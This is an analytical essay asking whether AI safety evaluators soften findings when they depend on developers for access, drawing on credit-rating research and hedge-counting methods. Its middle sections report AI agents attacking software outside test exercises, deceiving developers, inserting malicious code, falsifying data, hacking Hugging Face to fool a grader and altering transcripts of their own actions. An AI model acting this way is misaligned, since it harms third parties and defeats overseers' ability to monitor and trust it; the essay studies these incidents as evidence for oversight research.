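The models also differ in strength. UK AISI estimates that through most of 2025, leading open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones at cyber tasks. METR's three reports produced without company involvement covered DeepSeek and Qwen models and came out in the first half of that year. An evaluator would find less to be alarmed about in a weaker model, so calm wording about DeepSeek would not show that METR is just as frank about OpenAI. An evaluator that has read a developer's answers about its training can also recommend specific changes, whereas one with no contact at the company has little to base recommendations on.

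There are too few reports for statistics to help much. Even if METR made a strong recommendation in two of the three uninvolved reports and in only three of the twelve partnership reports, the p-value for the difference would be about 0.24. All four evaluations that METR has listed since June 2025 were partnerships, so the number of uninvolved reports is not growing.

METR could improve the comparison by testing a released OpenAI or Anthropic model without an agreement and comparing the result with its partnership report on the same model. Even without an agreement, though, METR would still want the developer's cooperation on future tests. METR has no such relationship to protect with DeepSeek, but it also has no DeepSeek partnership report to use for comparison. No report on METR's list avoids both problems.

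UK AISI's tests of open-weight Chinese models could also be compared with its tests of closed American ones. UK AISI and CAISI together assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. The difference in strength between the models again complicates the comparison, and government institutes might have their own reasons to emphasise that a foreign rival is behind.

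### What testers found in GPT-6 Astra

Several outside organisations tested GPT-6 Astra within weeks of its release by OpenAI in September 2026. UK AISI, Apollo Research and Irregular all depended on OpenAI for access. Readers can compare their findings with OpenAI's own account, but can't infer from them how an unaffiliated tester would have described the model.

OpenAI's main claim about Astra's behaviour was that the model is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it keeps more reliably to what people intend and permit. In one test, OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking exercises and planted a shortcut, a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the models had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol attacked that system in 55.4 per cent of cases and Astra in none.

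UK AISI got the opposite ranking from a different test. It simulated hard hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been enabled by accident. Astra sometimes attacked open-source software outside the exercise, invented identities to deceive developers, and inserted malicious code into their projects. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

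Both rankings may be correct. OpenAI's test covered two planted services, and the company acknowledges that a zero there is limited evidence about other tasks. OpenAI designed the test after the Hugging Face incident. It says it did not train Astra on copies of that situation, but its training did penalise cheating in general. Astra may have learned to leave nearby infrastructure alone but not strangers' software. UK AISI's percentages also count completed attacks, so Sol's lower rate could partly reflect weaker skills. Weaker skills are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because UK AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models.

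The system card contained an earlier version of the institute's findings. When the instructions left it unclear whether the internet was off limits, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 samples, or 12 per cent. When the instructions prohibited internet use more explicitly, it misbehaved in 2 of 500. The section on UK AISI's tests gave no figures for Sol. A reader in early September could therefore learn that Astra sometimes attacked outside targets, but not that it did so more often than Sol, with which OpenAI was comparing it favourably. The comparison of how often the two models attacked outside targets became public on September 28.

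The evidence doesn't support the suspicion that OpenAI printed a softened figure, even though its document gives 12 per cent and UK AISI's later figure is 29.2 per cent. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the document came out, and it may have changed the scenarios, the settings or the definition of an attack. Help Net Security does not reconcile the two figures or give the number of runs behind the later one. Settling the matter would require UK AISI's results for each scenario in both rounds.

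There is better evidence that OpenAI gave the finding little prominence. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, points out that OpenAI included its own flattering comparison with Sol in the launch announcement but omitted the outside findings. OpenAI did not withhold those findings, since it had published them in the system card, but many more people read a launch announcement than a long technical document.

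Apollo ranked the models in the same order as OpenAI did. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. Apollo also included a warning that an evaluator eager to please could have left out, and OpenAI published it. The warning was that low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests were not substantial evidence either way, because Apollo had only three days and because Astra's reasoning often showed that it knew it was being tested (in 50.6 per cent of samples at maximum effort).

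Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* has a friendlier tone and thanks OpenAI for its "commitment to testing and security". It also reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and that offensive use of the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems". The abilities Irregular saw did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

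Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that, three months later, Astra took control of UK AISI's simulated network, which the institute described as hardened, in all 11 completed runs. This December result doesn't contradict Irregular's statement, because the tests differed enough that Astra could have failed Irregular's and passed UK AISI's with the same abilities. Irregular used current commercial products, while UK AISI built a small network with no human defenders and one of the main Windows protections turned off. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended.

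OpenAI's own wording is another reason to doubt that Irregular softened this finding for its client. The company wrote in the system card that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems". It is hard to see why Irregular would try to please OpenAI by playing down an ability that OpenAI was itself announcing. A developer may gain from a reputation for powerful models, so it may not always want the milder version of a finding.

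### Epoch AI's test of o3

In an older case, the developer reported the higher figure. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored more than 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems built by Epoch AI, a research organisation. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch ran the test itself and got about 10 per cent.

Epoch suggested several innocent explanations. OpenAI might have used more computing power or a stronger internal setup, and the two organizations had run different sets of problems. The released o3 also differed from the model OpenAI had tested in December. The gap was large, but the two evaluations had almost nothing in common except the names of the model and the test.

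Epoch was not fully unaffiliated either, because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's agreement with OpenAI prevented it from disclosing the funding until around the time of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open. It then published a score less than half of OpenAI's, so the funding evidently did not stop it from contradicting OpenAI. But it had just been through a public controversy and had a strong reason to demonstrate its independence. The result also concerned mathematical skill, which developers like to advertise, so it may be a poor guide to how evaluators treat findings about danger.

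### Three accounts of the Hugging Face attack

Comparing accounts of a single event avoids the problem of different versions and settings. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and three parties published accounts. Hugging Face released its post-mortem on July 29. OpenAI's technical report and the investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt came out on August 26. Forlini (2026) compared them in the Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

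| Account | What it adds | What it omits or could not cover |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Warning signs from May onward, staff responses to alerts, what the agents took, planned remedies | The agents' exact prompt, code from the attack and real messages between agents, according to Forlini |
| Wijk and colleagues | Numbers of agents and messages, the agents' reasoning and motives, tampering with transcripts | The May incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation and remedies, all outside the agreed scope |
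| Hugging Face | Lines of code and evidence from the attacked systems | Events inside OpenAI, which Hugging Face could not observe directly |

OpenAI itself disclosed some of the most embarrassing facts about its supervision. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a test called ExploitGym, in which agents were using a software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On July 5, after the store had crashed, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The company took the store offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and agents broke out to the internet the next day.

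OpenAI had excluded its own investigation process from what the outsiders were asked to examine, so a reader who relied only on their report would have had no independent assessment of how the company responded. In this case, OpenAI disclosed more about its failures than the terms allowed the outsiders to disclose, so not every difference between the reports was due to the outsiders softening their findings.

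The two accounts published on August 26 also differ in how they describe the agents' motives. In its introduction, OpenAI calls the agents' actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". Wijk and colleagues describe less innocent motives. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers to their tasks. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that scorer. They also studied how to alter records of their own actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated.

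The two descriptions are compatible, and OpenAI discusses cheating elsewhere in its report. But a reader of OpenAI's introduction could imagine overeager test-takers, while the outsiders describe an organised attempt to deceive the grader. The outsiders' version is harsher even though they edited it for tone after hearing from OpenAI. We can't tell from this comparison how much harsher it was before those edits.

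Hugging Face is the closest of the three to an unaffiliated source. It had its own records of the attack and, as the victim, did not need OpenAI's permission to describe what had happened on its systems. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face could check both figures against its own logs and contradict OpenAI if they were too low. It could not use those logs to check how many agents took part, what they were trying to achieve, or what OpenAI's staff had decided on June 27.

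## What did comparing issuer-paid and investor-paid credit ratings show?

Finance offers a comparison that is missing for AI models. A credit rating agency assesses how likely a borrower is to repay its debts and publishes a letter grade. Borrowers pay the largest agencies for their own grades, which gives those agencies a reason to grade generously, much as an evaluator that depends on a developer for access has a reason to keep that developer happy. A few agencies charge investors instead. Because both kinds of agency grade the same companies, economists have been able to compare thousands of pairs of grades to test whether payment by the borrower makes a difference.

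### Two agencies and one borrower

Standard and Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch charge the issuer, the company or government that sells the bond. A better rating usually lets the issuer borrow at lower interest, and an issuer that dislikes its rating can take future business to another agency. Egan-Jones, a much smaller American agency founded in 1995, charges investors, who want early warning that a borrower is in trouble. S&P and Moody's charged investors until the 1970s. They switched largely because information-sharing technology let investors use ratings without paying for them, according to Lee, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting conflicts of interest in credit rating changes*.

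Researchers compare credit ratings by converting the letters to numbers. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) uses a scale on which AAA is 1, AA+ is 2, and so on, so A- is 7 and BBB is 9. Each step is called a notch, so if S&P rates a company A- and Egan-Jones rates it BBB, S&P's rating is two notches more favourable. The difference can matter financially. Under the American insurance rules that Fazeli describes, an insurer must hold 40 cents of its own capital against every $100 of bonds rated A-, and $1.30 if they are rated BBB.

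The two-notch gap doesn't show which agency was right. S&P may have rated a paying client too generously, or it may have seen confidential forecasts that Egan-Jones never saw. Leaving honest disagreement aside, the gap equals S&P's bias minus Egan-Jones's bias. A two-notch gap would appear if S&P was two notches too generous and Egan-Jones was right, or if S&P was right and Egan-Jones was two notches too harsh. If both were two notches too generous, there would be no gap. Researchers therefore needed other evidence to interpret the gap.

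### S&P's change of payer in 1974

S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, four years after Moody's. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's.

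The comparison with Moody's matters because economic conditions also changed in those years. In an invented example where 1 is the best category, a recession moves Moody's average rating from 3.0 to 3.3 and S&P's from 3.2 to 3.3. S&P has become more lenient relative to Moody's by 0.2 of a category, because it marked the same bonds down by 0.1 while Moody's marked them down by 0.3. Without the comparison, S&P would appear to have become slightly stricter.

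The real effect was about that size, roughly 20 per cent of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. It lowered the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. Jiang and colleagues found the increase only among bonds with higher expected rating fees, where S&P had more to earn, or lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain from a higher rating. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have raised other ratings as well.

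Issuer payment changes the agency's incentives, but the contract also gives the agency access to the company's non-public information. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same changes of payer and reaches a more favorable conclusion. The more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits, and those agencies became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to investor-paid ones. On this account, S&P raised some ratings because it had learned favorable information about the borrowers.

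Both accounts could be true, with S&P learning more about its borrowers and also being too generous to the ones that paid most. The selective increase is evidence of inflation, though perhaps weaker than it first seems, because weak borrowers may also be the ones whose confidential plans reveal most. METR's mild verdict on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was ambiguous in the same way, because it rested partly on what OpenAI had told METR. With bonds, researchers could at least check the optimistic ratings against later profits and defaults.

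### Where S&P rated higher than Egan-Jones

Strobl and Xia (2012) looked for rating inflation without relying on a change in who paid for the ratings. They tested whether S&P was more likely to rate a company above Egan-Jones's grade when it had a stronger reason to please that company. It was more likely to do so when the company had more short-term debt, had a newly appointed chief executive or finance chief, or had used S&P for a smaller share of its past bonds. Egan-Jones reproduces their abstract on *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies*, its page of research that is mostly flattering to the agency.

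All three conditions plausibly mean that S&P had business to win or lose soon. Short-term debt needs frequent renewal, for instance, and new managers may reconsider which agency they use. There is no obvious reason why ordinary differences in method would follow this pattern. S&P having better information might explain it, since a new finance chief may have plans that only S&P hears about.

*Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* (Badoer, Demiroglu and James, 2019) used defaults to distinguish inflated ratings from honest disagreement. Among companies with the same S&P grade, those that Egan-Jones rated lower went on to default more often than those on which the agencies agreed. But companies that Egan-Jones rated higher defaulted at about the same rate as those on which the agencies agreed. If both agencies were making honest errors, the companies that Egan-Jones rated higher should have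 defaulted somewhat less often.

They also studied companies that lost stock analysts when brokerage firms merged or closed, a change in scrutiny that S&P had not chosen. Those analysts' forecasts could have exposed an overly generous rating. After the losses, S&P became more likely to rate these companies above Egan-Jones's grade, compared with similar companies that had kept their analysts. This is good evidence that S&P's leniency depended partly on the chance of getting caught. The finding was unfavourable to S&P, for which James had previously worked as a paid expert in litigation.

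Scrutiny from Egan-Jones also seems to have affected S&P's ratings. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it, using about 12,000 observations of 588 companies between 1999 and 2011. Xia estimated each company's risk of default with a standard financial model and measured how closely S&P's ratings followed it. According to the CFA Institute's digest of the paper (2014), S&P's ratings became three times more responsive to that risk after Egan-Jones began its coverage.

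S&P seemed to react only where Egan-Jones's rating was lower than its own. If it had been copying a better-informed rival, it should have moved its ratings up as well as down. The result suggests that criticism from a second agency can discipline the first. But once S&P knows that Egan-Jones is rating the same issuers, the gap between their ratings may shrink, and a later comparison may show little sign of a bias that used to be large. The same could happen if AI evaluators knew that an unaffiliated tester would soon publish on the same model.

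An agency can also be too lenient by downgrading late. Both S&P and Moody's rated Lehman Brothers in the A range in the week before it filed for bankruptcy in September 2008, and Moody's cut its rating by ten notches on the day of the filing. In *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness*, Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis (2013) studied which agencies changed their ratings first between July 1997 and December 2007 by testing whether one agency's rating changes helped to predict another's.

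Earlier research, on data up to mid-2002, had found that Egan-Jones's downgrades predicted those of the issuer-paid agencies, but not the reverse. When Berwart and colleagues added later years, each side's downgrades predicted the other's. A downgrade by Egan-Jones made downgrades by the issuer-paid agencies more likely for up to six months, and their downgrades made one by Egan-Jones more likely for up to four months. Egan-Jones still mostly led on upgrades. The pattern changed after American regulatory reforms, which fits the view that the large agencies became quicker when their market position was under threat. Egan-Jones may also have begun to follow the large agencies, in which case its ratings were no longer fully independent. An AI tester's report is likewise not fully independent if the tester reads the developer's system card before writing it.

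### When the issuer-paid agency was stricter

Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that the issuer-paid agencies S&P and Fitch were not both more lenient than Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict, with similar or lower accuracy. Qin and Zhou concluded that neither payment model produced stricter or more accurate ratings than the other.

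A test of accuracy has to count false alarms as well as missed defaults, because an agency could predict every default by giving every company a very low rating. *Are issuer paid ratings really better*, a blog post on a 2023 version of the research, reproduces a chart that plots false alarms against missed defaults. At a given rate of false alarms, S&P's ratings predicted more of the defaults than Egan-Jones's did, over both one year and three years. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often but also reversed them more often.

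The result is a serious objection to treating Egan-Jones as the honest standard, but it does not rule out that S&P inflates ratings for particular clients. For example, S&P could be one notch stricter than Egan-Jones on 90 companies and two notches more generous on its 10 best customers. It would then be 0.7 notches stricter on average, and with its greater resources it may well be more accurate overall, while still favouring those 10 customers.

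Lee and colleagues report that Egan-Jones had 17 analysts and supervisors in 2018 and relied on public information, while S&P had 1,557 analysts and access to issuers' management. Such a difference in resources can easily make an honest agency less accurate than a biased one.

Poor judgement can also look like favouritism. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, examines S&P's ratings of bonds backed by risky American mortgages between July 2007 and June 2009, when issuers had almost stopped selling new ones, so there were hardly any fees left to win. In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS expected losses on 292 of the 400 bonds in a set of market indices. S&P still rated 96 of the 292 as investment grade (BBB- or better), including 24 as AAA.

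Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked skill, since the usual incentive was gone. That may be too quick, because an agency that has rated a bond AAA has a reason not to admit its mistake even when no new fee is at stake. But the case shows that a rating can be far too high for years without anyone at the agency privately believing it should be lower, and in that situation the agency isn't softening its findings.

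In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana left out Egan-Jones, so they did not have to choose an honest comparator. They studied loans whose interest rate depends by contract on the borrower's credit rating. In one loan to Disney, a downgrade from A+ to A cost the company nothing, but a further downgrade to A- could cost up to $225,000 a year. The contract therefore showed how much each downgrade would cost the agency's client.

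They found that a downgrade was 26 per cent less likely than average in any given quarter when it would cost the borrower one standard deviation more. The pattern held when they compared the same borrower or the same loan over time, and it was no weaker after S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over their conduct before the financial crisis. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, compared Moody's with Egan-Jones on 750 American issuers between 2011 and 2018 and found no sign that Moody's favoured companies at the edge of a rating category, where a change matters most. Evidence on the years since the crisis is mixed, but the test based on actual loan contracts measures the client's stake more directly.

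### Egan-Jones's own incentives

Egan-Jones's customers don't always want accurate ratings either. Insurers earn more from bonds that pay high interest, and they can hold less capital against bonds with good ratings. An insurer may therefore welcome a generous rating on a risky bond, and an agency that sells to investors has a reason to give one. In Fazeli's summary of the argument, the conflict of interest is then with the regulator, who relies on the rating to limit risk.

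Fazeli tested this on ratings from 2013 to 2015, controlling for many features of the bonds and their issuers. In the main sample of 768 ratings, the odds of a better rating category from Egan-Jones were about 2.8 times as high for bonds in the top quarter by interest as for those in the bottom quarter. The estimate is imprecise, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost no effect to about eight times the odds. Moody's ratings showed no such pattern. High interest usually means that investors see more risk, so the favourable ratings are suspicious, but Egan-Jones might have spotted strengths that investors had missed. The bonds' later default record would help to show which explanation is right.

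An investor may also have bet on the company, through a long position that gains if the company does well or a short position that gains if it does badly. Tang, Peytcheva and Li, in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, gave graduate business students the output of a credit rating model and told them which position an important client held. The students gave higher ratings when the client was long and lower ones when it was short. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated. The experiment shows that the bias is possible but not how common it is, because the participants were not professional analysts and were told the client's position outright.

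Egan-Jones sometimes knew whether its subscribers held long or short positions. In 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sanctioned the agency for, among other things, falsely stating that it did not know this. Tang and colleagues report that in at least three instances, information about a client's position had reached Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst. This shows that Egan-Jones had an opportunity for bias, but not that it changed any rating to suit a client.

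The evidence of influence is much better in a later case. In July 2019 a client complained about a delayed rating and threatened to take its business away, according to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Egan-Jones Ratings Company and Sean Egan* (2022). Egan told a colleague he was worried about losing the client. Egan-Jones issued a BBB+ rating, and the client objected but sent no written evidence. Egan then had the analyst on the case develop a new rating tool. The analyst proposed BBB+ again, but Egan and another committee member, relying on the new tool, voted for A-. Egan-Jones settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid a $1.7 million penalty. The SEC brought a case against S&P five months later, alleging that its commercial staff had tried to pressure analysts over a rating in 2017.

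An investor who saw only the A- could not have distinguished it from any other A-, and a one-notch difference is well within ordinary disagreement between agencies. The SEC could reconstruct what happened because it had emails, committee votes and the analyst's two recommendations. Those records meet the standard for softening far better than any gap between two agencies' grades, because they show that the responsible analyst had reached a harsher judgement than the agency published.

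Egan-Jones may also be too harsh. It built its reputation on early warnings about companies such as Enron and Lehman Brothers, so missing a default would hurt it badly. Lee and colleagues found that it was more likely than Moody's to downgrade issuers rated below B-, but not consistently more likely to downgrade stronger ones. They attribute this to Egan-Jones protecting its reputation, but acknowledge that Moody's may have been reluctant to downgrade its clients.

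An AI tester that has no agreement with the developer avoids one kind of pressure, but it can still have similar motives. It may need a striking result to attract attention, it may sell protection against the danger it reports, or it may hope that the developer will hire it later. If such a tester describes a model as more dangerous than METR does, METR may have softened its report, or the tester may have exaggerated.

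### What AI evaluation lacks

Researchers who compared credit ratings had far more data than anyone has for AI evaluations. Xia's study alone covered 588 companies, with about twenty observations each on average, while METR lists fifteen model evaluations. American rules also require registered rating agencies to publish their rating histories within two years. AI evaluators publish under contracts that may let the developer redact, so the harshest reports could be missing from a comparison.

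AI evaluators have no common scale of severity, whereas S&P and Egan-Jones use the same letters and define them in the same way. Badoer and colleagues chose that pair for this reason. They did not compare Moody's directly with Egan-Jones because Moody's ratings also reflect how much lenders would lose in a default, so even grades that look interchangeable can measure different things. The wording of AI reports varies much more, and nobody has established how many notches separate "low-risk incremental improvement" from "meaningful risk to real-world systems". METR's time horizon is a number, but it measures what a model can do, not how worried METR is about it.

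No AI evaluator seems to have changed its terms on a known date while a second evaluator's terms stayed the same, as happened with S&P's switch in 1974. The nearest case is METR, which needed a developer's approval for some reports and not for others. But the two groups of reports also dealt with different questions, so a difference in tone could have several causes. Herpfer and Maturana's method would require many findings from one evaluator and an estimate of what each would cost the developer. A finding that pushes a model over a risk threshold and delays its release is clearly expensive, but there is no contract where an outsider could look up the amount.

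The outcome measure is also much weaker for AI evaluations than for credit ratings. Defaults are usually public and dated, and enough companies default for researchers to compare default rates across rating grades. Serious AI incidents are rarer and harder to trace to a danger that a particular report should have mentioned. If a developer fixes a fault after a good warning, the incident that would have confirmed the warning may also never happen.

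Even with all of these conditions in place, comparing grades would catch softening more easily than withholding. A rating agency condenses what it knows into one letter grade, so ignoring a damaging fact is likely to make the grade too high. AI evaluators usually report many separate findings, and leaving one out may not change the overall verdict. Two evaluators could both call a model low-risk even though one had left out an attack that succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, and comparing their verdicts would not reveal the omission.

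## Does evaluators' wording change after a dispute over access?

An outsider could study a single AI evaluator by comparing the wording of its reports over time, whereas the economists who studied credit ratings needed two agencies to compare. If the evaluator criticises a developer, loses access for a while, and then writes "may" and "suggests" where it used to write "does" and "shows", the dispute may have made it more cautious. This method requires only published reports, and a computer can do much of the counting. But it is hard to measure tone reliably and to connect a change in tone to the dispute.

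### Measuring how certain a report sounds

The simplest measure is the number of hedge words, such as "may", "might", "possibly" and "appears", per 1,000 words of text. Anyone can repeat the count, but it doesn't account for context. "The agent could disable the monitor" may describe a proven ability, and "May" may be the month. The count also misses caution expressed in other words. METR judged the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible". That verdict is carefully qualified, but a typical list would include none of these words as hedges.

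A trained classifier learns from sentences that people have labelled as certain or uncertain, so it can take some account of context. Farkas, Vincze and colleagues (2010), in *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task*, reported a competition between such systems. Each system's score combined the share of its flagged sentences that were uncertain with the share of uncertain sentences it found. The best score was 86.4 out of 100 on biomedical papers and 60.2 on Wikipedia articles. If both shares are equal, a score of 60 means that the system misses four in ten uncertain sentences and that four in ten of its flags are wrong.

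The best score fell to 57.3 when systems also had to mark which words in the biomedical papers each hedge applied to. Marking those words matters for evaluation reports because a hedge may cover only part of a sentence. In "the agent, which escaped in 6 of 10 runs, was possibly trying to cheat", the word "possibly" applies to the motive but not to the escape.

No comparable accuracy figures seem to exist for AI evaluation reports. If a classifier made the same errors throughout, they would mostly make a real change harder to detect. But its errors probably depend on the subject, so an evaluator that moved from biology questions to hacking agents might seem to become more cautious only because it wrote "could" more often.

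Human coders can rate how strongly whole claims are worded. An analyst removes the names and dates, and two coders rate each claim separately, without knowing whether it came before or after the dispute. Hiding the timing is hard with technical reports, because a time horizon of 11 hours shows roughly when a model came out. Someone who knows enough to rate the claims may well recognise the report.

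*Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) examined 72 reports of clinical trials whose main result was not statistically significant. Human readers looked for "spin", meaning wording that presented the treatment as beneficial anyway or drew attention away from the main result, and found it in the conclusions of 58.3 per cent of the abstracts. These readers knew that the main result had not reached significance, whereas coders of an AI report have only the evidence that the evaluator chose or was allowed to publish. The study also counted wording as spin whatever the motive, so even perfect coding would not show whether anyone had put pressure on the writer.

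Whichever method analysts use, they need to count hedges on claims of danger separately from hedges on reassurances. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) called it "plausible" that Opus 4.6 was misaligned in ways that Anthropic's tests had missed. That hedge weakens a claim of danger, whereas a hedge on "the model is safe" makes a report more worrying. An evaluator eager to please would add hedges to claims of danger and remove them from reassurances, so the total might not change. To get separate counts, a person or a very good classifier has to sort the claims first.

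### Comparing reports before and after a dispute

A dispute here means that a developer refuses, narrows or threatens to end an evaluator's access because of something the evaluator published or planned to publish. Delays caused by a late product don't count, and neither do government orders that would have applied whatever the evaluator wrote. The analyst should set the date the dispute began before counting anything, because it is otherwise easy to pick the date that produces the largest change. The date of the first news report may be too late, since the evaluator may have known of the trouble weeks earlier.

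A comparison group helps separate the effect of the dispute from changes that affect everyone. The study of S&P's change of payer used Moody's for this purpose. The evaluator's reports on other developers could serve as the comparison, but they may lead to an underestimate of the effect, because an evaluator punished by one company may become more careful with all of them. Reports by other evaluators could be used instead, but those evaluators read the same news and may also become more careful.

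Disputes tend to follow unusually harsh reports, and the next report would probably be milder even if nobody had complained, just as a cooler day usually follows an unusually hot one. A comparison group doesn't remove this problem, so the analyst should compare the later reports with the evaluator's longer record, leaving out the report that led to the dispute.

Small numbers are the most stubborn obstacle. Suppose an evaluator published 12 reports before a dispute and 4 after it, with an average of 12 hedges per 1,000 words before and a standard deviation of 4 between reports. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

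4 × √(1/12 + 1/4) ≈ 2.3.

A test at the usual 5 per cent level has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change if the change is about 2.8 standard errors, or about 6.5 hedges per 1,000 words. That is more than half the original rate, and about 19 extra hedges in a 3,000-word report. An evaluator that added two hedges to its most important sentence would raise the report's rate by less than one hedge per 1,000 words.

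Even 6.5 is slightly optimistic, because the analyst also has to estimate the standard deviation from only 16 reports, and allowing for that raises the figure to nearly 7. Adding a comparison group of the same size makes the estimate fairer, but the group's own random variation raises the smallest detectable change to about 9, three-quarters of the original rate. Without a comparison group, detecting a change of 3 hedges would take about 28 reports from before the dispute and 28 from after it. METR's whole list of model evaluations has fewer than 28 entries.

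### UK AISI's exclusions in September 2026

In the best-known recent loss of access, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, without letting UK AISI test it first. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and similar American organisations still had access. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol. The institute reportedly did not get early access to those models either, although British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

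On August 4, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported UK AISI's disclosure that agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet. The institute had found 19 such instances in 122 attempts at two hacking exercises. In the worst case, Mythos 5 created a GitHub account and tried to win over the maintainer of an open-source project as part of an attack. Anthropic withheld its next Mythos model four weeks later, and the timing could suggest punishment for the disclosure.

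Other explanations fit better. Politico reported on September 24 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and gives the official reason, that the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The US had already imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 in June, before the institute's incident report.

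A senior American official said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", yet UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier. Perhaps US authorities had already reviewed Astra, or perhaps the official made a recent practice sound older than it was. It is also unclear whether the request caused Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. But according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had the model.

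If nationality decided who got access, a British institute that had praised every Anthropic model would have lost it too. In that case, the exclusion is about equally likely whether or not Anthropic resented the incident report, so it is almost no evidence either way. METR's experience also gives little reason to suspect resentment. It had criticised Anthropic's risk reports in March and May and found weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring, but on September 22 it published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also featured in UK AISI's incident report, but OpenAI still let the institute test Astra soon afterwards.

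An exclusion of this kind is also a poor test of whether punishment changes an evaluator's wording. If UK AISI did not lose access because of its criticism, it had no new reason to think criticism was risky. It might still have become more cautious after seeing how easily it could lose access, or blunter because it had less to lose for a while. Neither change would show how METR would react if a developer cut it off over a harsh report.

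### Whether UK AISI's later reports read differently

UK AISI published two posts on the behaviour of named frontier models between the first exclusion and the end of October. On September 28, four days after Politico's story, it reported GPT-6 Astra's attacks in simulations. On October 23, it examined why Mythos 5 had attempted its attack in July. The titles and summaries of both posts state the misconduct without hedges such as "may" or "possibly", and so did the summaries from July and August. The August title referred to "unsanctioned agent behaviour" and the October title to "alignment failures", which is, if anything, harsher on the developer.

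The institute also hedged before the exclusion. In its technical paper on the July incident, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, it wrote that "to the best of our knowledge" no real-world harm had resulted, and that it was uncertain how far the model had recognised that its targets were real people. Both hedges describe real limits on what the institute could know, but a simple count of hedges would treat them as softening.

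This comparison can rule out an obvious retreat but not a subtle one, because most hedges appear in the body of a report and headlines are written to be clear. With only two later posts, or three including the December tests of the Astra models, a change would be even harder to detect than in the calculation above, which uses four. The exclusion also affected which reports existed, because UK AISI could not write a pre-release report on a model it did not have. That missing report may have been the largest effect, and counting words in the existing reports would not detect it.

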